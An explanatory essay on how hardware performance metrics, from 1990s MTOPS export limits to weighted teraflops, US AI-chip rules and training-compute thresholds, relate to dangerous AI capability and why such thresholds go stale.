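# Can hardware performance metrics track dangerous AI capability over time?

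## What the metrics count and what they are meant to show

A hardware performance metric measures how much computing a machine can do, or how much someone has done with it. Governments use these metrics to decide which computers and chips companies may export, and which AI models bring extra legal duties for their developers. In the 1990s the United States and its allies limited computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). US rules on AI chips have used related speed measures since 2022. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead applies a threshold of 10^25 operations to the total computation used to train a model.

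The AI rules are meant to address dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as advanced hacking, help with biological weapons or automated AI research. Such capability is hard to measure, especially before the model exists, so regulators use the amount of arithmetic as a proxy because it is easy to measure. They attach a threshold to it, which is a value above which a legal duty or restriction applies. This works as long as the danger rises and falls with the amount of arithmetic.

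### Speed, amount and ability

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part, such as a single multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or computer, while total FLOP measures an amount of computation. People often confuse the two. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's speed is then the speedometer reading. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A chip half as fast would take two weeks to perform the same number.

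A chip's speed also depends on how many binary digits (bits) each number takes up, so a speed figure is incomplete without the bit width. Nvidia's later H100 chip runs at close to 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre.

A finished model's ability is distinct from either quantity, and researchers gauge it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single score. Two models trained with the same number of operations can get quite different scores.

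Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Most of today's leading models are trained in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and regards most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer gives the model tasks, such as writing code or solving science problems, and rewards good results.

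Heim and Koessler thought that the stages after pretraining should not count toward a threshold. In 2024 the adjustments that developers made in those stages usually took around 1% as many operations as pretraining itself, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. A year later Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that the later stages took about 20% of total operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers. Leaving out these stages was a harmless simplification in 2024, but it has become less accurate since.

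Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce its answers. It counts as training compute only if the developer generates those answers as part of training.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Someone who knows about the hardware can multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time in seconds

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. Real training runs fall well short of it, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Erben and colleagues put the usual speed at 20% to 60% of the peak. Meta reached 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on H100 chips, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) often assumes 30% where developers published no figure.

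For example, 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, might run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

To reach the EU's 10^25 threshold, the same developer would need about 3,200 of these chips for the same 90 days, or the original 1,000 for a little over nine months. If an outsider knows every input except the share of peak speed, the plausible range of 20% to 60% gives an estimate between 1.6 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^24.

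Someone who knows about the model can use a shorter formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) traces the rule to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. By this rule, a model with 70 billion parameters and 7.4 trillion training tokens takes 3.1 × 10^24 operations to train, the same as the total for the thousand chips above. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active parameters count.

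Reinforcement learning needs a different multiplier. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model generates attempts at a task, using two operations per parameter for each token. A reference copy of the model then processes the same text, which takes another two, and the training step takes the usual six, for a total of ten. This multiplier applies to the tokens the model generated, and outsiders seldom know how many there were.

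By the same reasoning, inference takes about two operations per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes 1.4 × 10^14 operations, and about 22 billion such answers would take as much compute as the model's training. A service with 100 million users who each ask for ten answers a day would produce that many in about three weeks.

Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates of training compute across 23 cases and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That gap matters little when the thresholds under discussion differ by a factor of ten. The hardware formula counts all the work the chips did, including work that a legal definition might leave out. The developer can apply the other formula before training starts, once it has chosen the model's size and the amount of data.

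### From chips to danger

Every hardware metric for AI relies on some stretch of one chain of inference:

hardware speed → training compute → general ability → dangerous capability

A limit on chip speed tracks dangerous capability only if chip speed predicts training compute, training compute predicts general capability, and general capability predicts dangerous capability. A threshold on training compute depends on the last two of these relationships, and a general benchmark score depends only on the last.

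Training compute is calculated from hardware speed, the number of chips, and how long they run. A buyer who cannot get fast chips can therefore use more slow ones or run them for longer. A speed limit makes a large training run more expensive and more difficult, but does not rule it out.

The arrow from training compute to general ability is the interesting one, and what made it plausible was the discovery of scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates the resources spent on training to the model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Lower is better. The usual form is a power law, roughly

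loss ≈ a × (training compute)^(−b)

with a and b constants that researchers estimate from data. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by about the same proportion. (More careful versions add a floor below which the loss cannot fall.) Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger runs reach lower loss. A curve this regular let developers forecast the result of a run before they paid for it, and it gave regulators grounds to think that a count of operations carried real information about the model.

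But loss does not directly measure ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and that scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. That may be right, but a nearly correct sum is often useless in practice too. Erben and colleagues report that compute weakly predicts average results over many tasks and does not reliably predict results on any single task. This is a problem for regulators, who are usually concerned with a few particular tasks. A scaling law also describes only one way of building models, so the curve shifts when methods improve.

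The last step, from general ability to dangerous capability, holds because many skills can be used for good or harm. A model that can find flaws in a program for its owner to fix can also find them for an attacker. How much harm follows depends on who has the model and how good the defences are, which a count of operations does not measure.

Heim and Koessler accept all this. They trace the chain from compute through loss and capabilities to risk, find each correlation imperfect, and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. These imperfections compound. As a hypothetical example, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

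They still defend training compute as a metric, mostly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so it can be used to decide which training runs to watch, unlike a better proxy that is available only once the model is finished. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. And for a given method, a developer who cheats by cutting compute gets a weaker model.

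### How a metric goes stale

A metric that once worked can stop working in several ways, and some metrics never worked for the danger in question.

- The metered quantity becomes common. The speed that a dollar buys in machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, by an estimate that Heim and Koessler cite, so a speed that once marked out a special-order machine ends up in commodity hardware, the chips and computers that ordinary buyers get in volume.
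- Developers need less of it. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.
- Something unmetered substitutes for it. A developer can have a model work longer on each answer instead of training it for longer, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold rules, finds none that attaches a duty to inference.
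- Makers design to the number. Erben and colleagues suggest counting a model built out of several others by its largest component alone, and admit that a developer could hide operations by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.
- It never measured the danger. When researchers set MegaSyn, a small specialised model for designing drugs, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

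A regulator can try to keep up by moving the threshold, but has reasons to raise it and lower it at the same time. Raising it would account for cheaper hardware, which lets more and more models cross it, while lowering it would account for better methods, which let models below it reach the ability that first caused concern.

Lowering the threshold does not help much with small specialised models either. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for several kinds of harmful campaign with that needed for ordinary work such as transcribing customer calls, predicting protein structures and detecting spam. The amounts overlap, so a threshold low enough to block the campaigns would also disrupt much of the ordinary work.

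### Filters, verdicts and moving thresholds

How much this matters depends on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. Regulators can use a metric as a first filter, examining models above the threshold more closely before deciding what their developers must do. Or they can judge how risky a model is from the metric alone. An export limit can work either way, since officials can review the buyer and intended use for sales above the limit or refuse all such sales.

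Most people who defend training compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, defend them as filters. Heim and Koessler point to an EU law that requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose, though nobody thinks a platform becomes dangerous at exactly that number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI (GPAI), the European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

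*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the thresholds' modest purpose, which is to filter models for closer examination. This seems right, but it answers developers who complain of red tape better than it answers Hooker. A harmless model that the filter catches goes through some testing and paperwork, but a dangerous one that it misses may never be examined closely. Better methods, longer inference and small specialised models all lead to such misses.

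Thresholds also differ in whether they are a fixed number of operations or move with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind would cover. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, up from roughly 30 in April 2025. In their median forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

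The steady number would suit an agency with a small staff, but a moving threshold selects models by rank, and a model's danger need not depend on its rank. If the largest runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, the pace Kumar and Manning cite, a developer who repeats today's largest run a year and a half from now will fall below the threshold, with a model at least as capable as the one that needed scrutiny the first time. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which developers seldom publish and outsiders can misjudge. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

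## Computer export limits from the 1990s onward

Computer export limits provide the longest record of a government relying on a hardware metric. From 1992 to 2006, the United States used speed in MTOPS to decide which computers needed an export licence. It raised the limit almost a thousandfold over that period, then changed the unit to weighted teraflops (WT), which it still applies to whole computers. Officials worried about the military use of computers in nuclear weapons, missiles, code-breaking and anti-submarine warfare, all of which took a great deal of computing.

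### From named machines to a number

Export controls on computers predate the performance metrics later used to set their limits. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee called CoCom to keep Western technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's forces. Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed approval from the US Commerce Department. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, found few Cold War cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained a Western supercomputer and used it.

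Export controls on supercomputers worked partly because the machines were hard to smuggle or run in secret. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described them as large, heavy machines that manufacturers built in small numbers. They kept records of their users and needed the manufacturer's support for years. Personal computers are easier to smuggle and to use in secret, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling early models such as the IBM PC-XT. It then had to define the boundary between ordinary computers and supercomputers.

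The United States first identified supercomputers for export control by model name. Under a 1984 accord, it and Japan, the two main makers, kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. Companies objected that the terms were secret. In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed its first public threshold of 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a computer from 1976.

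MTOPS came from CoCom, which adopted it in June 1990 as the unit of a measure called composite theoretical performance. The formula took the peak rate at which each processor could carry out operations, on whole numbers as well as fractional ones. It multiplied that rate by a factor for word length, which is the number of bits in each number:

word-length factor = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counted as one, a 32-bit operation as two thirds, and an 8-bit operation as about 0.42. The formula then summed across the machine's processors, adjusting for how they were connected. Anyone with the hardware specifications could work out the rating without running a program. According to Goodman and colleagues, the designers wanted a simple measure that did not depend on software and fitted many kinds of machine.

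MTOPS was simple, but it gave only a theoretical peak. Officials, company representatives and academics who reviewed the measure in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

### Tiers and thresholds

In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, each with its own rules for computer exports. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to Tier 2, which included much of Latin America, Africa and Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and its limit depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing.

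McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, trace most of the changes.

| Level (MTOPS) | What it applied to | Announced or agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Supercomputers, most destinations | June 1991 | 1992 |
| 1,500 | Supercomputers, most destinations | December 1993 | February 1994 |
| 2,000 | Licences for military buyers, tier 3 | October 1995 | January 1996 |
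| 7,000 | Licences for civilian buyers, tier 3 | October 1995 | January 1996 |
| 12,500 | Advance notice of sales, tier 3 | February 2000 | August 2000 |
| 28,000 | Licences for all buyers, tier 3 | August 2000 | August 2000 |
| 85,000 | Licences for all buyers, tier 3 | January 2001 | Early 2001 |
| 190,000 | Licences for all buyers, tier 3 | January 2002 | March 2002 |

Accounts of this history often differ by several months because an announcement, a rule and its legal effect could each have a different date. For example, the President made the 28,000 limit effective immediately on 30 August 2000, Commerce amended its regulations on 13 October, and the matching level for advance notice took effect only on 26 February 2001.

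The 12,500 figure was the threshold for giving notice, not for needing a licence. Under a defence law for fiscal year 1998, an exporter had to tell Commerce before selling a computer above the notice level to a tier 3 country. If officials objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The law also required the President to justify each new notice level to Congress and wait six months before it took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

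The licence limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold in about six years, from 7,000 to 190,000, doubling roughly every 15 months.

The distinction between military and civilian buyers was hard to apply because many Chinese state companies had close ties to the army. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained 17 American computers without a licence, and that an IBM subsidiary had pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. US inspectors could sometimes visit an exported machine to confirm its location, but they could not determine from a visit what it was calculating.

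### Is there any number that would work?

Goodman and colleagues asked whether any limit still made sense. They argued that the policy rested on three premises: some important military problems require fast computers, some country of concern has the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that let governments control them. A limit has no purpose without the first two premises and no effect without the third.

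They derived a range for the export limit from these premises. The lower end is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer control, either because makers sell it widely through many channels or because the countries of concern already have something as good. The upper end is the lowest speed above that point at which important military applications become possible. Officials who set the limit below this range spend money trying to control computers that buyers will get anyway, while a limit above it allows applications that the policy exists to prevent.

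In mid-1995 the lower end stood at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of research and weapons-design applications began at about 7,000, and a group of military operations, such as detailed battlefield weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. This left room for a limit between 5,000 and 7,000. But the study projected that the lower end would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which would leave no room below the first group, and would pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, well above the start of the second. The study recommended a review at least every twelve months.

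The upper end could also move, because the smallest computer adequate for a problem of fixed size shrinks as people improve algorithms and software. AI's compute requirements are falling for the same reason. The study pictured each application as a stalactite whose tip marks the minimum computer speed it needs. The speed of uncontrollable computers rises from below, and once it reaches the tip, an export limit can no longer prevent that application. New applications and larger versions of old ones that need fast computers keep appearing, so a valid limit may still exist, but someone has to keep checking that these applications matter.

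The 1994 export limit of 1,500 MTOPS was too high to cover some computers that had already been used to design weapons. By a widely quoted figure that McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat, engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter, on a Cray rated at only 958 MTOPS. Building the F-22 also took aircraft engineers and factories, and a country without them could not have built it even with a computer a hundred times faster.

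The government set the tier 3 limit for civilian buyers at 7,000, the top of the study's range. It set the limit for military buyers at 2,000, which the study implied was too low to enforce. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at 2,000. A lower limit for military buyers works only if sellers can identify those buyers and keep ordinary machines away from them.

GAO also criticized the study, finding no empirical evidence for the claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. It thought the criteria were vague because under them a product might become hard to track at 200 units sold or at several thousand. It also found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American suppliers without restrictions.

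The dispute was partly about what "uncontrollable" meant. GAO asked whether a buyer could get the same machine from another country, while the Stanford study examined whether anyone could keep track of American machines once they were on the open market. A computer can be available only from American firms and still be impossible to track. GAO was right that the study had not measured leakage or the cost of preventing it. But the study's forecast held up rather well. By late 2000, the industry expected to sell four-processor computers of about 24,000 MTOPS in volume, somewhat above what the study had predicted for the end of the decade.

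A harder problem for the limits was that a computer could become more dangerous while its rating stayed the same. The Energy Department concluded in 1998 that the value of a fast computer for nuclear weapons work depended on the weapon and, even more, on good data from past tests. A new nuclear state could design its first, simple weapons on personal computers. After their test explosions that May, India and Pakistan could make better use of machines in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

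Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". Many applications mattered to national security, but few strongly met all the conditions, which required an application to be extremely important, likely to attract a country of concern, and badly held back without a computer that governments could still control.

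### Ordinary processors reached the limits

The limits first ran into trouble because cheap hardware kept improving. In 1991, the National Academies panel called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. It cited Sun workstations, desktop machines for engineers, whose price fell from about $10,000 per million instructions per second in 1985 to less than $750 in 1990. Within two years, makers of graphics workstations found that their products counted as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited one of these companies, Silicon Graphics, in early 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limits.

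By 2000 the US government was setting export limits by forecasting which computers would be widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains how it arrived at a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A 6,100 MTOPS processor was due in the autumn, and the industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. The administration therefore set the limit slightly above that rating.

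The same method produced a limit of 190,000, the approximate rating of a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. The administration told Congress in December 2001 that ten named companies would make such servers widely available early in 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when auditors called the companies in the following months, only one of the ten, Unisys, was making one. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or not at all, because they saw no software or customers for the servers. The Commerce Department had relied on the industry's word and had not formally studied foreign supply.

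The limit was too low in the early 1990s, when it lagged behind the market and covered workstations. By 2002 it was too high for the market. This had little effect on trade because Commerce had received only 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and had approved all but one. By 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the supercomputer limit of ten years earlier.

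Buyers could also get around the limit by combining machines that fell below it. If cheap processors had been the only problem, frequent updates might have been enough, because officials could have kept the limit just above the best mass-market machine and still controlled everything faster.

### Buyers linked uncontrolled machines

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that divide up one problem and exchange results over a network. GAO reported in December 2000 that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President had announced in August. On paper, about twenty of the fastest mass-market processors, which nobody needed a licence to buy, would add up to that figure.

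Universities around the world taught how to link computers into clusters, and some of the software was free on the internet. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built a cluster. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". It estimated that linking the machines added only 10 to 30% to the price of the computers.

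MTOPS could not properly describe a cluster. Multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of machines ignores the time they spend handing out work and waiting for each other's results. Livermore found that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel computers. Some problems cannot be divided into parts, and some battlefield uses need answers faster than a cluster can produce them. Running a cluster also took a lot of manual work, though the laboratory pointed out that skilled labour was cheap in India and China.

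The Defense Department was divided over how much these handicaps mattered. In 2002, two of its senior offices believed that countries of concern could build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, making every limit on fast computers ineffective. But the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought the obstacles were still serious. A Defense Department study from October 2001 had concluded that clusters did not match American stand-alone machines and did not justify lifting export controls on all of those machines.

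In 2000, GAO called the controls ineffective because buyers could build clusters. In 2002, it objected to a higher limit because buyers could then purchase machines that they had trouble building themselves. Commerce quoted the 2000 report against this objection. GAO replied that clusters were still slower and took more effort, and that a limit of 190,000 would let buyers avoid those drawbacks.

These positions are compatible if the purpose of a limit is to slow a rival down. The limit's value then depends on the length of the delay, which neither side estimated. Extensive paperwork would be justified if it delayed submarine design by five years, but not by five weeks. A similar argument today is about whether AI developers can train one model across distant sites.

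### What a given speed allowed

The 1998 defence law already required the President to submit a report each time he raised the limit. The report had to cover the foreign supply of the computers being freed from control, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found that the reports dealt with the supply of individual machines and largely skipped the rest.

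The August 2000 report mentioned 22 military applications. Officials drew its material from a 1998 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, which listed 172 such applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change freed for civilian buyers. Officials did not explain in the report how any particular application would affect national security. They instead gave Congress general assurances, such as that most countries in tiers 2 and 3 were unlikely to use such computers effectively for military purposes.

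The next limit, 190,000 MTOPS, was no better justified. Defense officials told GAO that the administration chose it based on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on the machines' military uses. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. Another executive branch study had found that an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would already be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

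Defense officials reasonably doubted that anyone could draw up a complete list of uses. Engineers use whatever computer is available, so a program that ran on a 20,000 MTOPS machine did not necessarily need one, as GAO itself noted. But this excuse is a stronger argument against the metric than the auditors' criticism was. If officials could not tell which uses a given speed made possible, they knew only that MTOPS roughly measured how hard a computer was to buy, and had no reason to think it measured danger.

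Officials argued, reasonably, that a higher limit kept control over the few machines that mattered and stopped wasting effort on the rest. Commerce had issued 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997, which left more time to review each one. Commerce told GAO that most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting countries that had succeeded CoCom in 1996, wanted to abolish controls on computer hardware. The United States had refused and was looking for a way to control the computers of greatest strategic importance. The State Department added that most weapons work could run on uncontrolled computers and would just take slightly longer.

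This is a persuasive account of what governments could enforce, and the Stanford framework supports it. A rule that everyone can evade does little good and costs legitimate sellers money. The account is less persuasive about danger. The auditors asked how the government could be protecting the most important computers when it had lifted controls on those that met 98% of its own military's needs. The remaining 2% might have included the most sensitive work, such as advanced code-breaking, but the administration never showed that it did.

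In January 2001, when President Clinton raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, he said that he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed. He kept them because the 1998 law required them. That law also specified MTOPS, so officials who thought the unit was outdated could not simply drop it.

### Other ways to draw the line

Of the many remedies critics proposed, the simplest was to let the limit move or expire by itself. The National Academies panel suggested that each control end automatically, subject to appeal by government agencies, after two years for a product costing $4,000 or less and ten years for one costing $1 million or more. It also suggested treating a computer as a commodity and removing it from the control list once it met six of eight conditions, including a million units produced, a price below $25,000, a volume under one cubic metre and makers in at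 least two countries outside CoCom.

GAO collected twelve ideas from officials, laboratories and companies, several of which tied the limit to the market. For example, the Commerce Department could control any computer above a multiple of the latest mass-produced processor, or any computer fast enough for the Top 500, a public list of the world's fastest machines. Such a limit would never become outdated in the usual way, but it would have no connection to danger. A government official rejected a version based on sales for that reason.

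Other ideas changed the thing being measured:

- Counting processors would have been easy, but experts could not agree on what a processor was, and a count ignores differences in speed.
- A standard test program called Linpack measured real performance. Results varied with the operating system, however, and companies warned that designers could get round any particular test.
- Data speed between processor and memory would have singled out the special machines that clusters could not replace. It would have needed a new method of measurement, which the Defense Department was still studying.
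- Controls on network equipment would have struck at clusters directly, but factories all over the world already made it.

Most of the twelve did nothing about clusters. The last abandoned the performance threshold and asked the Defense Department to prepare countermeasures for rivals having the computers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, went further in 2001 and called for an end to the controls. It argued that neither MTOPS nor any other parameter adequately measured a system's performance.

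### Weighted teraflops

The United States kept its export controls on computers but stopped measuring performance in MTOPS. The Wassenaar members agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, explained that MTOPS no longer separated cheap, widely available computers from the special-order ones that worried the military.

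One source of error in MTOPS was its treatment of word length. Ordinary processors had gained instructions for video and sound that handled many short numbers at once. Because MTOPS gave partial credit for short numbers, these instructions raised a cheap chip's rating, overstating its scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The formula arguably understated the ability of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and so suit many scientific and military simulations.

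The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, one takes the peak rate of such operations in trillions per second and multiplies it by a weight. The rating of the computer is the sum:

WT = (weight × peak rate) added up over all processors

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The bureau called the lower figure a rough approximation of how the two kinds compared over a representative range of programs. The licence limit for tier 3 became 0.75 WT, which corresponds to different raw speeds:

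- ordinary processors: 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion operations per second
- vector processors: 0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second

A vector machine therefore reached the limit at a third of the speed of a non-vector machine. The formula reflected an older argument for higher limits, that controlling a few hundred machines is practical but controlling a million is not. In 2000 industry experts estimated the world market for traditional, specialised supercomputers at about 300 a year.

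The Bureau of Industry and Security also recorded that it had rejected counting processors and using formulas that included memory or the speed of connections between processors. Each alternative was either hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers than MTOPS had. Faster connections are what make a purpose-built supercomputer better than a cluster, so the government left out the most informative quantity because it was the hardest to collect. The State Department had been sceptical of the whole approach. It told GAO in 2002 that a similar measure, adjusted gigaflops, had the same problems as MTOPS and would be unacceptable to the Wassenaar partners, who accepted weighted teraflops three years later.

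In setting the 0.75 WT level, the bureau cited the needs and purchases of the Defense and Energy departments, what governments could control, fairness between competing products, and what tier 3 countries could already achieve, as shown by Chinese clusters on the Top 500 list. This was a broader basis than a forecast of next year's servers. The new limit was also about 24 times higher than the 190,000 limit. An Itanium processor of 2001 could perform about 3.2 billion high-precision operations per second, so the 32-processor server behind the 190,000 limit comes to roughly 0.03 WT.

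The rule still used a forecast for computer software and technology. The Wassenaar members set a separate level of 0.04 WT for these, based on the chips manufacturers expected to be producing by the end of 2007.

The change dealt with the first cause of failure better than the second. The weights ranked single machines more sensibly, but the formula does not add together the performance of computers joined only by an ordinary local network, so a buyer could still link as many uncontrolled machines as it could afford. The limit also kept rising with the hardware. It went up in steps to 29 WT in the late 2010s and 70 WT in the early 2020s, about 93 times the original figure. It doubled roughly every two and a half years, more slowly than under MTOPS.

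### High precision and AI chips

Weighted teraflops suited the computing that worried officials in 2006. Simulations of explosions or of air flowing over a wing often need 64-bit numbers because they advance in many small steps, and a rounding error in one step carries into the next. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting billions of parameters by small amounts, but it doesn't need 64-bit numbers because it tolerates a good deal of rounding. Developers therefore use numbers of 16 bits or fewer to save time, memory and power.

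Chip makers have responded by devoting more of each chip to arithmetic on short numbers. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 performs up to 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and nearly 1,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The later B300 is more than twice as fast on 16-bit numbers but performs only a little over one trillion 64-bit operations per second. Applying the weight for ordinary processors gives about 20 WT for the H100 and about 0.4 WT for the B300.

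The better AI chip thus has about a fiftieth of the older chip's rating and would have fallen under the 2006 limit. Reaching 70 WT would take more than 180 of them. The 2006 formula excluded short-number arithmetic because counting it exaggerated what a cheap processor could do for science, but AI turned out to run on that arithmetic. When the United States decided to restrict AI chips in 2022, it needed a metric that counted those operations again. It now uses total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operand.

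## US export limits on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China according to how fast each chip could calculate. The main metric is now total processing performance (TPP). Exporters need a licence to send China a data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. That limit has not changed in four years, but officials have repeatedly changed the other metrics they use alongside it, and Nvidia, the leading maker, has kept building chips that stay within the limits.

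The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists the dangers, including the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, faster military decision-making, radar jamming and mass surveillance. The bureau argued that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries, so exporters can hardly tell what a chip is for. The 2022 rule therefore treated civilian and military buyers alike, unlike the limits of the 1990s, and officials reviewed most license applications with a presumption of denial.

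### Speed multiplied by bits

The formula is short:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can handle numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses whichever length gives the highest result. Nvidia's specifications give these figures for three of its chips:

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillions per second) | × 16 | 8-bit speed (trillions per second) | × 8 |
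|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 624 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 296 | 2,368 |

Halving the length of the numbers these chips process doubles their speed, so their TPP rating stays the same. TPP also gives much less weight to operations on short numbers than MTOPS did. An 8-bit operation counted 42% as much as a 64-bit one under MTOPS, but counts an eighth as much under TPP.

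The A100, which came out in 2020, exceeds the limit by only 4%. Officials very likely chose 4,800 in order to catch it.

### Nvidia slowed the connections

Under the original 2022 limit, a chip needed a licence if its speed times bits reached 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The second condition made some sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, and slow connections had limited the 1990s clusters. It also spared gaming cards, which can be fast but have no such links.

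The A100's links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s, and then with the H800, an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence because only chips that met both conditions needed one. A chipmaker could therefore avoid the licence requirement by reducing whichever of the two measures mattered less to its customers.

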